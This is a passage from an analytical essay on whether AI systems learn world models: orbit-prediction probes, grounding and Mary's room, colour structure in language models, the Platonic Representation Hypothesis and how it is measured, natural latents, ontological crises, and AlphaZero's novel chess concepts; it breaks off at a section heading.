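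Researchers trained new networks on coordinates given as ordinary numbers, adding random noise so that the networks learned to recover from small errors. A network that could see 100 past positions represented orbits much as Kepler did, by their ellipses. Simple readings of its activations gave the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly, and the force less well. When a network could see only the last two positions, the readings gave the force better than the ellipse, accounting for about 99.9% of the variation in the force.

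The reason is in the equations of motion. Without any force, a planet would repeat its last step exactly. Gravity bends its path, so over a short interval Δt

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)².

Two positions aren't enough for a network to fit an ellipse to the planet's past path, so it needs the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Every orbit had the same star, so the force depended only on position, which made the task easier than the original. Liu and colleagues also had to know which quantities to look for. The Keplerian network predicted better over long stretches, so training for accurate prediction doesn't favor the Newtonian one.

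Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the coordinate tokens and added physics to the training instead. They measured how closely the directions of a network's forces matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the average for random directions. An ordinary network scored 0.34 after tuning on 25 known forces per orbit. Their best variant scored 0.54, equivalent to an error of 57 degrees on every force. It used positions relative to the star and had extra training on how its internal state should change as the planet moves. A different variant predicted ordinary orbits best, with less than half the squared error, even though the directions of its forces were less accurate.

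Results from video models are more encouraging. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) tested six models that had learned to predict video without any training aimed at physics. Given two seconds of earlier video, five reproduced all the physical laws in the tests, including an effect barely present in their training data. Two other models, trained from scratch, fitted the data more closely but failed on new poses and scenes that the first group handled.

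## Language models and colour: what text alone conveys about the senses

Unlike a video model, which receives pictures of the world it has to predict, a language model trained on text alone receives only what people have written about colours and smells.

The philosopher Frank Jackson described a person in a similar position in 1982. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has read every physical fact about colour there, including which wavelengths a ripe tomato reflects and what they do to the eye and the brain. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns something, and since she already knew every physical fact, he concluded that some facts aren't physical. (He later changed his mind.)

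### What Mary lacks

If Jackson was right, what it is like to see red is a fact that Mary didn't know. Anyone who has seen red can think this fact, so it isn't beyond human minds in Hofweber's sense. But Mary couldn't have learned it from any book, and a system without vision might never be able to represent it.

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow answered that Mary gains no new facts, only the abilities to recognise red at sight, remember it and imagine it. Similarly, someone who has read everything about swimming and then learns to swim doesn't discover a new fact about water. Earl Conee thought that Mary had lacked only the experience itself, as a person can know a great deal about Paris without having been there. On either view, the library in Mary's room could have contained every fact about colour.

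In 1974, Thomas Nagel had reached a conclusion like Jackson's by considering bats, which find their way by listening to the echoes of their own cries. He argued that a person could know everything about a bat's sonar and brain without knowing what it is like to be a bat, so there are facts that no human language can express.

A text-only language model lacks even the sensory experience of Mary, the colour scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who has lived only in a black-and-white room. She has seen shades of grey and held objects, so she can connect words for brightness and shape to her own experience.

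### A Chinese dictionary and an octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more characters. He called this the symbol grounding problem. He proposed that some words must connect directly to what the learner can see and handle, and that text can then supply others. Someone who can already recognise horses and stripes, for example, can learn from a description to recognise a zebra. A text-only model has no such words to start from. *Language writ large* holds that language models lack this grounding completely, and suggests that constraints inherent in human language may explain some of the coherence of their output.

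The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument in 2020. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and one day cuts the cable and replies in place of one of them. It can keep up small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to use some sticks as a weapon, the octopus has no useful answer. Bender and Koller concluded that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone.

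The octopus fails partly because it has read so little. A current language model has processed many texts about bears and will give sensible advice about them. But this doesn't refute Bender and Koller's claim about meaning, because they could say that the model gives good advice without its words referring to bears.

Text depends on the things people write about. People write "red" near "tomato" more often than "blue" because of how tomatoes look, so patterns in text carry information about tomatoes, much as tree rings carry information about past weather.

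*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, 2023) distinguishes five kinds of grounding and argues that the important one is reference, meaning whether a model's internal states are about things in the world. Roughly, a state is about something if it carries information about that thing and the system acquired the state because the information was useful. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some models meet this condition, particularly those trained further on people's ratings of answers, because people tend to prefer true answers, and which answers are true depends on the world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that this leaves open whether the models understand anything, since the philosopher John Searle thought that understanding requires awareness of understanding. The condition for reference is a low standard, since a thermostat's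 "too cold" state is about the room's temperature in the same sense.

Other philosophers explain meaning without starting from reference. In Robert Brandom's inferentialism, the meaning of "red" depends on what follows from calling something red (it is coloured, it isn't green) and on what entitles a speaker to say so. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that this theory suits language models, which handle such connections well, but concede that it fits awkwardly with how the models process numbers. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, uses Brandom to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Fenoglio argues that people who assert that a tomato is red make a commitment they can be held to, whereas a model makes none, so its human readers have to decide whether its output is correct. This is a good point about responsibility, but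 it doesn't show how much information about colour a model has.

### How much colour is in the text

Colour is a convenient test because psychologists have measured how alike colours look to people. The standard CIELAB system gives each colour three coordinates, and the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared these distances with the activations of models trained only on text. They took the 18 most common colour words in an American survey and calculated how similar a model's activations were for each of the 153 possible pairs.

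The correlation between the activations of BERT, an early language model, and human colour space reached 0.26. This means that if we pick two pairs of colours at random, such as red–orange and red–green, the activations and the colour space agree about 63% of the time on which pair is more alike, compared with 50% by chance. In a more targeted analysis, a weighted combination of 30 to 40 activations was enough to account for about 70% of the variation in the colours' coordinates. Simple counts of the words that occur near each colour word did almost as well as the activations.

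Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, showed OpenAI's models three examples of human ratings, then asked them to rate how alike two colours, tones or tastes were. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for colour and 0.57 for consonants. The best model's correlation was 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the timbre of instruments. The models' ratings of tones rose when two notes were exactly an octave apart, as people's do. GPT-4 was also trained on images, but it improved on the earlier models about as much for pitch as for colour.

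These models received colours as hex codes, such as #FF0000 for red, which specify how much red, green and blue light a screen should produce. The codes are much more precise than words, and a model could do fairly well by arithmetic on them, but that doesn't explain all the results. When the researchers asked GPT-4 in Russian to name 330 colours, it divided the blues into *sinij* and *goluboj*, as Russian speakers do, although the codes were the same as in English.

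More recent models show the same mixture of success and failure. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) used phrases that people had written to describe colours in ten languages. They compared the activations of five text-only models with human colour space. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match peaked at 0.20 to 0.26 in the early layers, then fell to 0.08 to 0.17 at the last layer. English phrases that contained a basic colour word, such as "bright red", scored three to four times as high as phrases without one, such as "dull teal".

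Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn how languages talk about colour and not how colours look, but their own results suggest this is too strong. A simple reading of one model's activations separated warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy. The matching score compares all the activations at once, including those that depend on the wording of a phrase, so it can be low even when a small part of the activations represents colour well.

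### Rating flowers and justice

Colour is only a small part of what the senses provide. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, used about 4,400 words that thousands of people had rated. Some questions had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Others asked how strongly people experience what a word refers to through each of six senses, or through actions with each of five parts of the body. The researchers asked two OpenAI models and two Google models the same questions, then checked whether a model's ratings matched individual people's ratings less closely than people's ratings matched each other's.

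| Type of question | Comparisons | Model showed no shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Not about the senses | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 |

All six successes for senses and movement came from GPT-4. Its lead over GPT-3.5, which had no training on images, was largest for questions closely related to vision. This suggests that training on images helps, but GPT-4 was also better than GPT-3.5 in many other ways.

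One way to test whether text can close the gap is to train a model further on relevant text. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, did this with GPT-4o-mini, using people's ratings of 2,358 English words. On a separate set of 1,572 words, the correlation between the model's pattern of similarities and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the model's ratings for movement also improved. Training on similar information presented as questions and answers helped much less.

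A model can learn from a few thousand numbers to predict how strongly people associate a word with smell. Mary could learn this from a table too, so these ratings are a poor test of whether a model lacks what she lacks.

Language models match people less closely when the question is less direct. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into types, such as feelings or word associations, and compared how often each type came up for each noun with people's answers. The best model's correlation with people was 0.38, while two groups of people would agree at about 0.97. Models listed more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and larger models were no closer to people than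 smaller ones. When the researchers asked for ratings on 14 scales instead, the best model reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.87.

The models therefore seem to have much of the information but to use it only when asked. This differs from how people think, though it isn't necessarily an error. A person who thinks of "justice" may remember being treated unfairly, and a model has no such memory.

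### What pictures add

Many current models learn from images as well as text, so researchers can compare models that differ mainly in whether they were trained on images. *Grounded Concreteness* (2026) compared Llama models with and without image training on text-only questions. The models with image training were more accurate, and their advantage was larger for questions about concrete things. Their ratings of words' concreteness were also closer to people's.

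*A failure of Imagination* (2026) used tasks that can be posed in words or as a picture but are much easier as a picture. Ordinary image training didn't make the models meaningfully better at the version in words. They had learned to use pictures they were given, but not to visualise what a text described. Further training on their own outputs did help, so this isn't a fixed limit of such models. A model can know that lemons are yellow without being able to picture an arrangement of lemons.

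In *Language models and the ineffable*, Trott points out a limitation of all experiments that use only words. Researchers have to state the task for a text-only model in words, and if words can express both the task and its answer, a model could in principle have learned the answer from words. Such tests therefore cannot detect a gap in the model's knowledge that words cannot express.

Trott also warns against inferring too much from one language. English speakers name smells much less consistently than colours, but the Jahai, a hunter-gatherer people, name both equally well. In Gäb's terms, many smells may be only weakly ineffable in English, because speakers could add the missing words.

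### Which colour is red?

A model that has learned from text exactly how different every two colours look might still be unable to identify which one is red. For example, twelve hues could be evenly spaced around a circle, like the hours on a clock. We can rotate the circle by any number of hours, with or without reflecting it, and the distances between hues stay the same. This gives 24 possible arrangements, and we can't determine from the distances which is correct.

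If one of the twelve gaps is wider than the others, only two arrangements remain, the original and one mirror image. A second gap that differs in size from all the others, anywhere except directly opposite the first, rules out the mirror image. Human colour space has many such irregularities. For example, the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue.

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, tested how much these irregularities help. People and models rated the differences between 93 colours, with the models again receiving hex codes. A program then matched the two sets of colours without labels, using only these ratings. Guessing would match about one colour correctly.

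| Compared with people's ratings | Correlation with labels | Colours matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 of 93 |
| CIELAB distances | 0.71 | 4 of 93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 of 93 |
| Distances between red, green and blue values | 0.60 | 5 of 93 |

CIELAB has nearly as high a correlation as GPT-4 but does little better than chance at the matching, so there can be a lot of disagreement about individual colours even when the correlation is high. Neither of the two simple formulas could produce GPT-4's result on its own. GPT-4 did slightly worse when given patches of colour instead of codes.

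Kawakita (2024), in *Is My "red" Your "red"?*, reports that the same method can match the colours of different groups of people with typical vision, but can't match the colours of people with typical vision to those of colour-blind people. This makes it unlikely that one typical group sees the colour circle rotated relative to another, though their experiences might still differ in a way that leaves all the similarities unchanged.

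### Pebbles, tomatoes and lawns

Even a perfect match of structure does not determine what the structure represents. The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we can know only the structure of the external world. If we label 93 pebbles with different colours and define the "distance" between two pebbles as the difference people see between the colours on their labels, the pebbles have exactly the structure that those 93 colours have in human colour space. The same could be done with any other 93 things, so saying only that some relation among them has this structure tells us little more than how many there are.

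Kawakita and colleagues avoid this objection because they chose the relation in advance, comparing ratings of how different colours look from one another instead of searching for any relation that would fit. But the knowledge that the ratings concern how colours look came from the researchers, not from the structure.

Hilary Putnam extended the problem to whole languages in 1981. In a world that contains only a red tomato and a green lawn, we could use "the tomato" to name the lawn and "the lawn" to name the tomato. We could then apply "red" to whatever swapped names with a red thing, and "green" to whatever swapped names with a green thing. "The tomato is red" would still be true, because it would describe the lawn, which swapped names with the red tomato. Every other sentence would also keep its truth value. The same procedure works for any number of things, so even all the true sentences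 together wouldn't determine what their words refer to.

The irregularities of colour space don't answer Putnam's argument. They remove the ambiguity in the colour circle because the meaning of "distance" stays fixed while the colours move, but in Putnam's argument the meanings of all the words change together.

A common reply is that "tomato" refers to tomatoes because tomatoes caused people to use the word as they do. Putnam answered that "caused" is just another word, open to the same reinterpretation. Defenders of the causal view say that the causing itself fixes the reference, whatever anyone means by "causing". They seem to be right, and their reply applies to language models as well as people. A model's use of "tomato" also goes back to tomatoes, through the people who wrote its training text. Mary could refer to red before she left her room, just as people today can refer to Socrates.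 If so, she lacked something other than a connection between the word and the colour.

### The case for learning from video and action

Some researchers think that text leaves out most of what an agent needs, regardless of whether text can convey meaning. The best known is Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start a company that builds world models. According to Fenoglio's summary, LeCun thinks language models lack grounding, planning and interaction with the physical world.

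In talks in 2025, LeCun compared how much data a child and a language model receive. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second, which comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes. A large language model trains on a similar amount of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, so the bytes aren't directly comparable, but LeCun argues that the repetition is useful because a learner can only discover regularities in data that contain them. Fei-Fei Li, whose company World Labs builds models of three-dimensional scenes, made a similar complaint that year, calling language models "wordsmiths in the dark".

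Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video by predicting its own internal representations of the missing parts of each clip, rather than their individual pixels. Researchers then trained it on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the effects of actions. Robot arms used it to pick up and move objects in laboratories that had supplied none of the training data.

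The rating experiments partly support LeCun, since models differed most from people on questions about movement. But the gains from a few thousand written ratings suggest that some of this gap came from how the models had learned to answer. The colour experiments are evidence against the claim that text conveys almost nothing about the senses.

How to move an arm is harder to learn from text than which colours are similar, because people rarely write down the details of movement. A robot arm with seven joints, recorded 50 times a second, produces 350 joint angles a second. These would fit easily into a text file, but nobody explains how to use a can opener this way. So LeCun's complaint is about what people happen to write, and it doesn't imply that any of the missing facts are impossible to express in symbols.

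Whether a camera would give a model what Mary gained depends on what she gained. If Lewis and Nemirow were right, she gained abilities, and a machine that can sort tomatoes by sight already has one of them, the ability to recognise red. If Jackson's original view was right, sorting tomatoes wouldn't show whether the machine had gained what Mary did, because it could sort them perfectly without there being anything it is like for it to see red.

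## Different networks, similar representations: the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A network trained only on photographs and a network trained only on text have no inputs in common. If both represent the same things as similar, they may have learned something about the world behind the photographs and the text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks' representations are already converging on one statistical model of reality as the networks grow and train on more data for more tasks. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows that things cast on a wall. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows.

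Huh and colleagues' main argument is that fewer representations are good enough for a hundred tasks than for one. The same reasoning explains why, in simulations by Berke and colleagues, nearly all creatures with thousands of payoff functions came to perceive amounts in the right order. Huh and colleagues add that larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and that training favours simple solutions, so two large networks should often find the same representation.

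They also describe an idealised world in which convergence is certain. The world is a sequence of events, and every event has exactly one picture and one sentence. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. Huh and colleagues show that the ideal network of this kind represents observations a and b so that

similarity(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant,

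where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. Suppose that rain and umbrellas each make up 1% of events, and that 0.5% of nearby pairs consist of rain and an umbrella. This is 50 times as often as if the two were unrelated, so the logarithm is about 3.9. Since pictures and sentences match events one to one, a network that sees only pictures and a network that reads only sentences will both arrive at 3.9.

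Real pictures and sentences don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues concede that language may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect networks to align only as far as their inputs carry the same information. Colour seems to be a favourable case for alignment. Huh and colleagues counted how often colours occur within a few pixels of each other in small photographs, then used the counts to arrange the colours. The result roughly matched how both people and language models arrange them.

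### Counting shared neighbours

Representational similarity is how far two networks agree on which inputs are alike. Huh and colleagues scored it by counting shared neighbours, the inputs that both networks represent as most similar to a given input. Suppose three captioned photographs show a living lion, dog and horse, and three more show bronze statues of the same animals. Based on appearance, the image network might represent the living lion as most similar to the living dog and horse. The language network might represent the living lion's caption as most similar to those of the lion statue and the living dog. The networks then share one of two neighbours, the living dog. If they share one of two for all six photographs, the score is 0.5.

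This is less impressive than it sounds, because two unrelated networks would score 0.4 on average. Two items picked at random from the other five include any given item with probability 2/5. With n items and k neighbours, the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1).

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and measured what fraction of each item's ten nearest neighbours two networks shared, which makes the chance level about 0.01. They compared the layers of each image network with the layers of each language network and kept the best match. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores, up to 0.16, which means the networks shared about 1.6 of every ten neighbours. That score is 16 times the chance level but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether it means strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment.

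### Correcting for chance

Neighbour counts ignore how far apart things are. Another common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two networks' complete tables of similarities, so it also depends on whether both networks put lions equally far from buses. Unrelated networks can get high CKA scores by chance. Two networks that each produced 1,024 random numbers for each of 1,024 items would score about 0.5 out of 1, and with 8,192 random numbers per item they would score about 0.89. Larger networks usually have more activations in each layer, so chance alone can make them look more alike.

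Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out this problem and a second one. Deeper networks have more layers, so the best match is chosen from more comparisons and tends to score higher by chance, just as the highest of a hundred die rolls is almost certainly a six. They corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and repeating the whole calculation many times. They took the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded as the new zero, and rescaled the rest so that a perfect score remained 1.

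They applied this to 204 pairs of an image network and a language network. The correction lowered the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them, and named this weaker claim after Plato's student Aristotle.

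Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction itself can make a trend disappear. Suppose the best match between layers scores 0.5 for a small language model and 0.6 for a large one. After shuffling, the best match usually comes from the layers most prone to chance agreement. Suppose it scores 0.2 for the small model and 0.45 for the large one. The corrected scores are (0.5 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.375 and (0.6 − 0.45)/0.55 = 0.27, so the large model now looks less aligned. But the layers that scored 0.6 may not be the ones prone to chance agreement. If their own chance level was only 0.2, their corrected score should have been 0.5.

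Shi and colleagues found that the correction had very different effects on four families of language models:

| Family | Correlation of CKA with model size, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

After correction for chance, the trend survived only in Pythia, where the scores rose faster with model size than the chance level did. When Shi and colleagues chose the middle or last layer in advance instead of searching for the best match, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families. They conclude that whether whole representations converge is still an open question.

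That seems right, but their evidence doesn't establish the original claim either. They tested only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and three of OpenLLaMA, too few to show a trend. Correcting every pair of layers separately, before picking the best, should have avoided the problem in the example above, but it also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, which Shi and colleagues had not predicted. When they scaled the middle layers' activations in a simpler way, the BLOOMZ trend reversed for both shared neighbours and CKA. A result that depends this much on how the researchers process the numbers is weak evidence about reality.

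### Agreement on kinds, disagreement on details

The shared-neighbour score also depends on the size of the collection. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten most similar to a photograph of a car may just be the other vehicles, because the set contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) looked for the ten nearest neighbours among 15 million captioned images instead, and the score for an image network and a language network fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of networks of the same type, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. With so many candidates, an image network can find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same model of car.

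The score stayed stable when they counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. The networks' representations therefore roughly match on what kind of thing a picture shows, but differ on which things of that kind are most alike. Shi and colleagues note that the ten nearest items in a larger collection test finer distinctions, so the fall in the ten-item score is at least partly an effect of scale. But two identical representations would have the same nearest neighbours at every scale.

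One possible explanation is that captions leave out most of what a picture shows. Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for images in a thousand categories. Agreement between the image and language networks improved until the captions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off. On a measure that ranks all the distances, it stayed at 51% to 58% of the level reached between two image networks. Koepke and colleagues compare the networks to the animals described by the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who thought that each species lives in its own perceptual world, such as a tick's world of warmth or a bat's world of echoes.

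You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, asked whether the important difference is between near and far, as Gröger and colleagues thought, or between links and distances. For each network, they found the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all 1,024 items. All 204 pairs of networks shared more of these links than expected by chance, and larger networks generally shared more. The researchers concluded that agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

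They then gave less credit for a shared link if the two networks disagreed about its length. At one setting, a 10% difference in length reduced a link's credit by about 60%. The score for shared neighbours fell to 39% of its original value, and the score for connecting links to 35%. As the requirement got stricter, the scores rose less with network size. So the evidence for agreement about distances is weak at both scales.

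The evidence for agreement beyond local neighbourhoods is also weaker than it looks. The shortest set of links that connects all the items always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those that networks shared. The new score therefore mostly measures the same local agreement as the old one.

### Whether the networks share a world or a source

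Even perfect agreement between networks might reflect their training data rather than the world. Photographs on the internet show what people chose to photograph, with cameras that record the light people can see. Text describes what people care about. An image network and a language model may both represent cars because people photograph cars and write about them. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could also make the systems resemble each other.

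A defender can reply that the hypothesis is about ever broader data. If networks trained on satellite images, medical scans, protein structures and everything else that instruments record still developed similar representations, human taste in photographs would hardly explain the convergence.

The critic answers that people also choose the instruments, their resolution and what to point them at. Physics also describes the world differently at different scales. It treats light as rays when the wavelength is negligible and as waves when it isn't, and neither description alone is convenient for the bright patterns where rays focus. More data might therefore lead to a patchwork of representations instead of a single one.

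Both points are fair, but neither refutes the hypothesis. An instrument limits which part of the world a network learns about, but it doesn't create what the network finds there, just as microscopes didn't create bacteria. Networks can also share a patchwork, as physicists do when they switch between treating light as rays and as waves in much the same situations. The critic's case against the existing evidence is stronger. All the networks in these tests learned from photographs, videos and text made by people, so the tests can't show whether their representations are similar because they reflect the same world or because the data came from the same source.

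Similarity scores also don't determine what the networks' representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. Suppose a state of a network occurs for dogs and for wolves in poor light. Like the jewel beetle's percept of the bottle, the state is sometimes wrong if it means "dog" but always right if it means "dog or badly lit wolf". Perfect agreement with a second network wouldn't show which meaning is correct. The paper suggests looking at what a representation does in a task. If a network guides a robot that feeds dogs, and feeding a wolf counts as a failure, there is some reason to say its state means "dog".

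*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks align but says Huh and colleagues never make clear what the networks converge to. In Huh and colleagues' idealised world, the shared reality is a sequence of events, which isn't a representation. They say an event can be the state of the world at some moment, or merely a label that connects observations that belong together. On the second reading, networks could converge completely while learning only how observations go together, which Kant would have regarded as knowledge of appearances.

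### Concepts that survive translation

Similarity scores measure whether networks' representations happen to match. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked in *Natural Latents* when an agent can be sure that another agent's representations contain a concept the first agent uses, however the other agent thinks. They assumed that the two agents make the same predictions but may explain them with different internal variables, as Kepler and Newton did with the motion of the planets.

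Suppose Alice and Bob each have two copies of the same newspaper. One copy has coffee stains and the other has torn pages, and the two kinds of damage are unrelated. Alice keeps track of the printed text. It meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given the text, nothing about one copy helps to predict the other.
- Redundancy: the text can be worked out from either copy alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. ("Latent" means the variable is part of the agent's explanation but not directly observed.) Bob might track something else, such as the text together with the coffee stains. But if his variable accounts for everything the copies share, he can work out Alice's text from it, because the text is what the copies share.

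The converse also holds. Bob could use the whole first copy as his variable, because once he knows it, nothing else connects it to the second. He could also use the whole second copy. For Alice's variable to be computable from whatever Bob uses, it must therefore be computable from each copy alone, which is the redundancy condition. So among variables that meet the mediation condition, natural latents are exactly the ones with a guaranteed translation.

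Wentworth's standard example in physics is a gas in a sealed container, where the two copies are the gas's state now and its state a little later. Its energy, volume and number of particles are the same at both times, so they can be calculated from either state. Collisions quickly scramble everything else, so once these three quantities are known, further details of the earlier state are almost useless for predicting the later one. Wentworth and Lorell's version compares separate regions of a gas in a fixed container and uses temperature instead. McCarthy's program that described coffee only by the positions and velocities of its molecules could therefore calculate the temperature from what it already represented, if it had the data.

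One objection is that such summaries are natural only for creatures interested in large-scale behaviour. Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, suggested that pressure would not be a useful abstraction for someone who cared about the exact position of a single particle. Wentworth answered that it would be, because even someone predicting that particle's later position could learn almost nothing from the earlier state beyond what the usual summary contains. This is a good answer for predictions made some time ahead, but over a billionth of a second the particle's own position and velocity matter far more.

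Most real cases meet the theorem's two conditions only approximately, though Wentworth and Lorell prove that small errors in meeting them lead only to small errors in translation. Natural latents don't always exist, and Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide their observations into parts, much as the theorem of Richens and colleagues needs someone to supply a list of states. The guarantee also doesn't cover concepts that fail the conditions, so a machine may still use concepts that people can't translate.

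### A machine that makes diamonds

Translation matters most when an agent's goal depends on an ontology that the agent later abandons. Suppose engineers build a machine to make as much diamond as possible. They give it an outdated chemistry in which atoms are indivisible and all carbon atoms weigh the same, and they define diamond as a crystal in which each carbon atom bonds to four others. The machine studies matter and replaces this chemistry with modern physics, which describes protons, neutrons and electrons.

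The new model contains no indivisible carbon atoms. Read literally, the goal now refers to nothing, so every plan produces no diamond and the machine has no basis for choosing between plans. It could instead count any nucleus with six protons as carbon. But about 1% of natural carbon has an extra neutron, which makes it heavier, and the old definition allowed only one weight. The question of whether a crystal made entirely of heavy carbon is a diamond can't be expressed in the old model.

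Peter de Blanc called this situation an ontological crisis in 2011. He argued that an agent must resolve it before it can plan towards its goal, and he explored ways to match states of the old model with states of the new one so that the two models behave as similarly as possible. The agent could then carry its goal over to the new model. For the diamond, though, a match that includes heavy carbon and one that excludes it may fit the old model about equally well.

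Natural latents help with part of this. Any piece of a diamond reveals the arrangement of its atoms, and once you know the arrangement, the jiggling of atoms in one piece is almost no help in predicting the jiggling in a distant one. So a later theory that fully explains why the pieces are alike must still contain the arrangement, and the machine won't lose the concept when it changes its physics. But the proportion of heavy carbon can also be worked out from any sizeable piece, so the new theory will contain that too. The theorem doesn't determine which of the two the engineers cared about. People would probably count a crystal of heavy carbon as diamond, since it looks the same and cuts glass just as well, but that depends on what they want diamonds for.

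The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, if true, would make such crises much easier to handle, because the machine's new concepts would end up close to those of people who had studied the same physics. The agreement researchers have found so far is too coarse for this. Representations that agree only this coarsely would place diamonds near rubies and far from buses, but the machine also has to distinguish diamonds from cubic zirconia.

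## AlphaZero's chess concepts: when a machine represents what people have no word for

The networks in the convergence tests may have picked up human concepts from human-made data. DeepMind's AlphaZero couldn't have, because it was given only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself until it was far stronger than any human player. Yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found in its activations many of the concepts that human players use.

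But a search for human concepts can't find concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) set out to find concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and then to teach them to people.

### Extracting a concept

Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a unit of knowledge that one agent can pass to another to help it with a task. They assume that AlphaZero represents each concept as a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer, so that the weighted sum of the activations measures how strongly the concept is present.

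AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations and comparing how they turn out. If it prefers one line of play to another, some concept may be the reason. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for weights that score the chosen line higher than the rejected ones at every step. (When a plan is meant to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the chosen line should score lower.)

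Suppose a layer has only three activations. After one move they are (2, 5, 1) on the chosen line and (2, 3, 4) on a rejected one. The second activation is higher on the chosen line and the third is lower, so either could explain the choice. After two moves they are (3, 4, 3) and (3, 2, 2). Only the second activation is higher on the chosen line both times, so the simplest weights that fit are (0, 1, 0). The real layer had 16,384 activations, and many sets of weights would fit, so the researchers chose the set with the smallest total size, which leaves most of the weights at zero.

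Most of the resulting candidates were useless, and two filters removed them. The first kept only concepts that another network could learn. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. It was trained on some of these positions and tested on the rest. Students trained on a concept's examples improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

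The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. In one late layer, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. A concept passed if the directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed its weights better than those from human games. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

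The novelty filter is weaker than it sounds, because it measures how AlphaZero's network responds to human games rather than what the players were thinking. A grandmaster might know an idea but avoid it as too risky. Schut and colleagues note that human players often choose safer or simpler moves because they have limited time and energy.

### Four grandmasters

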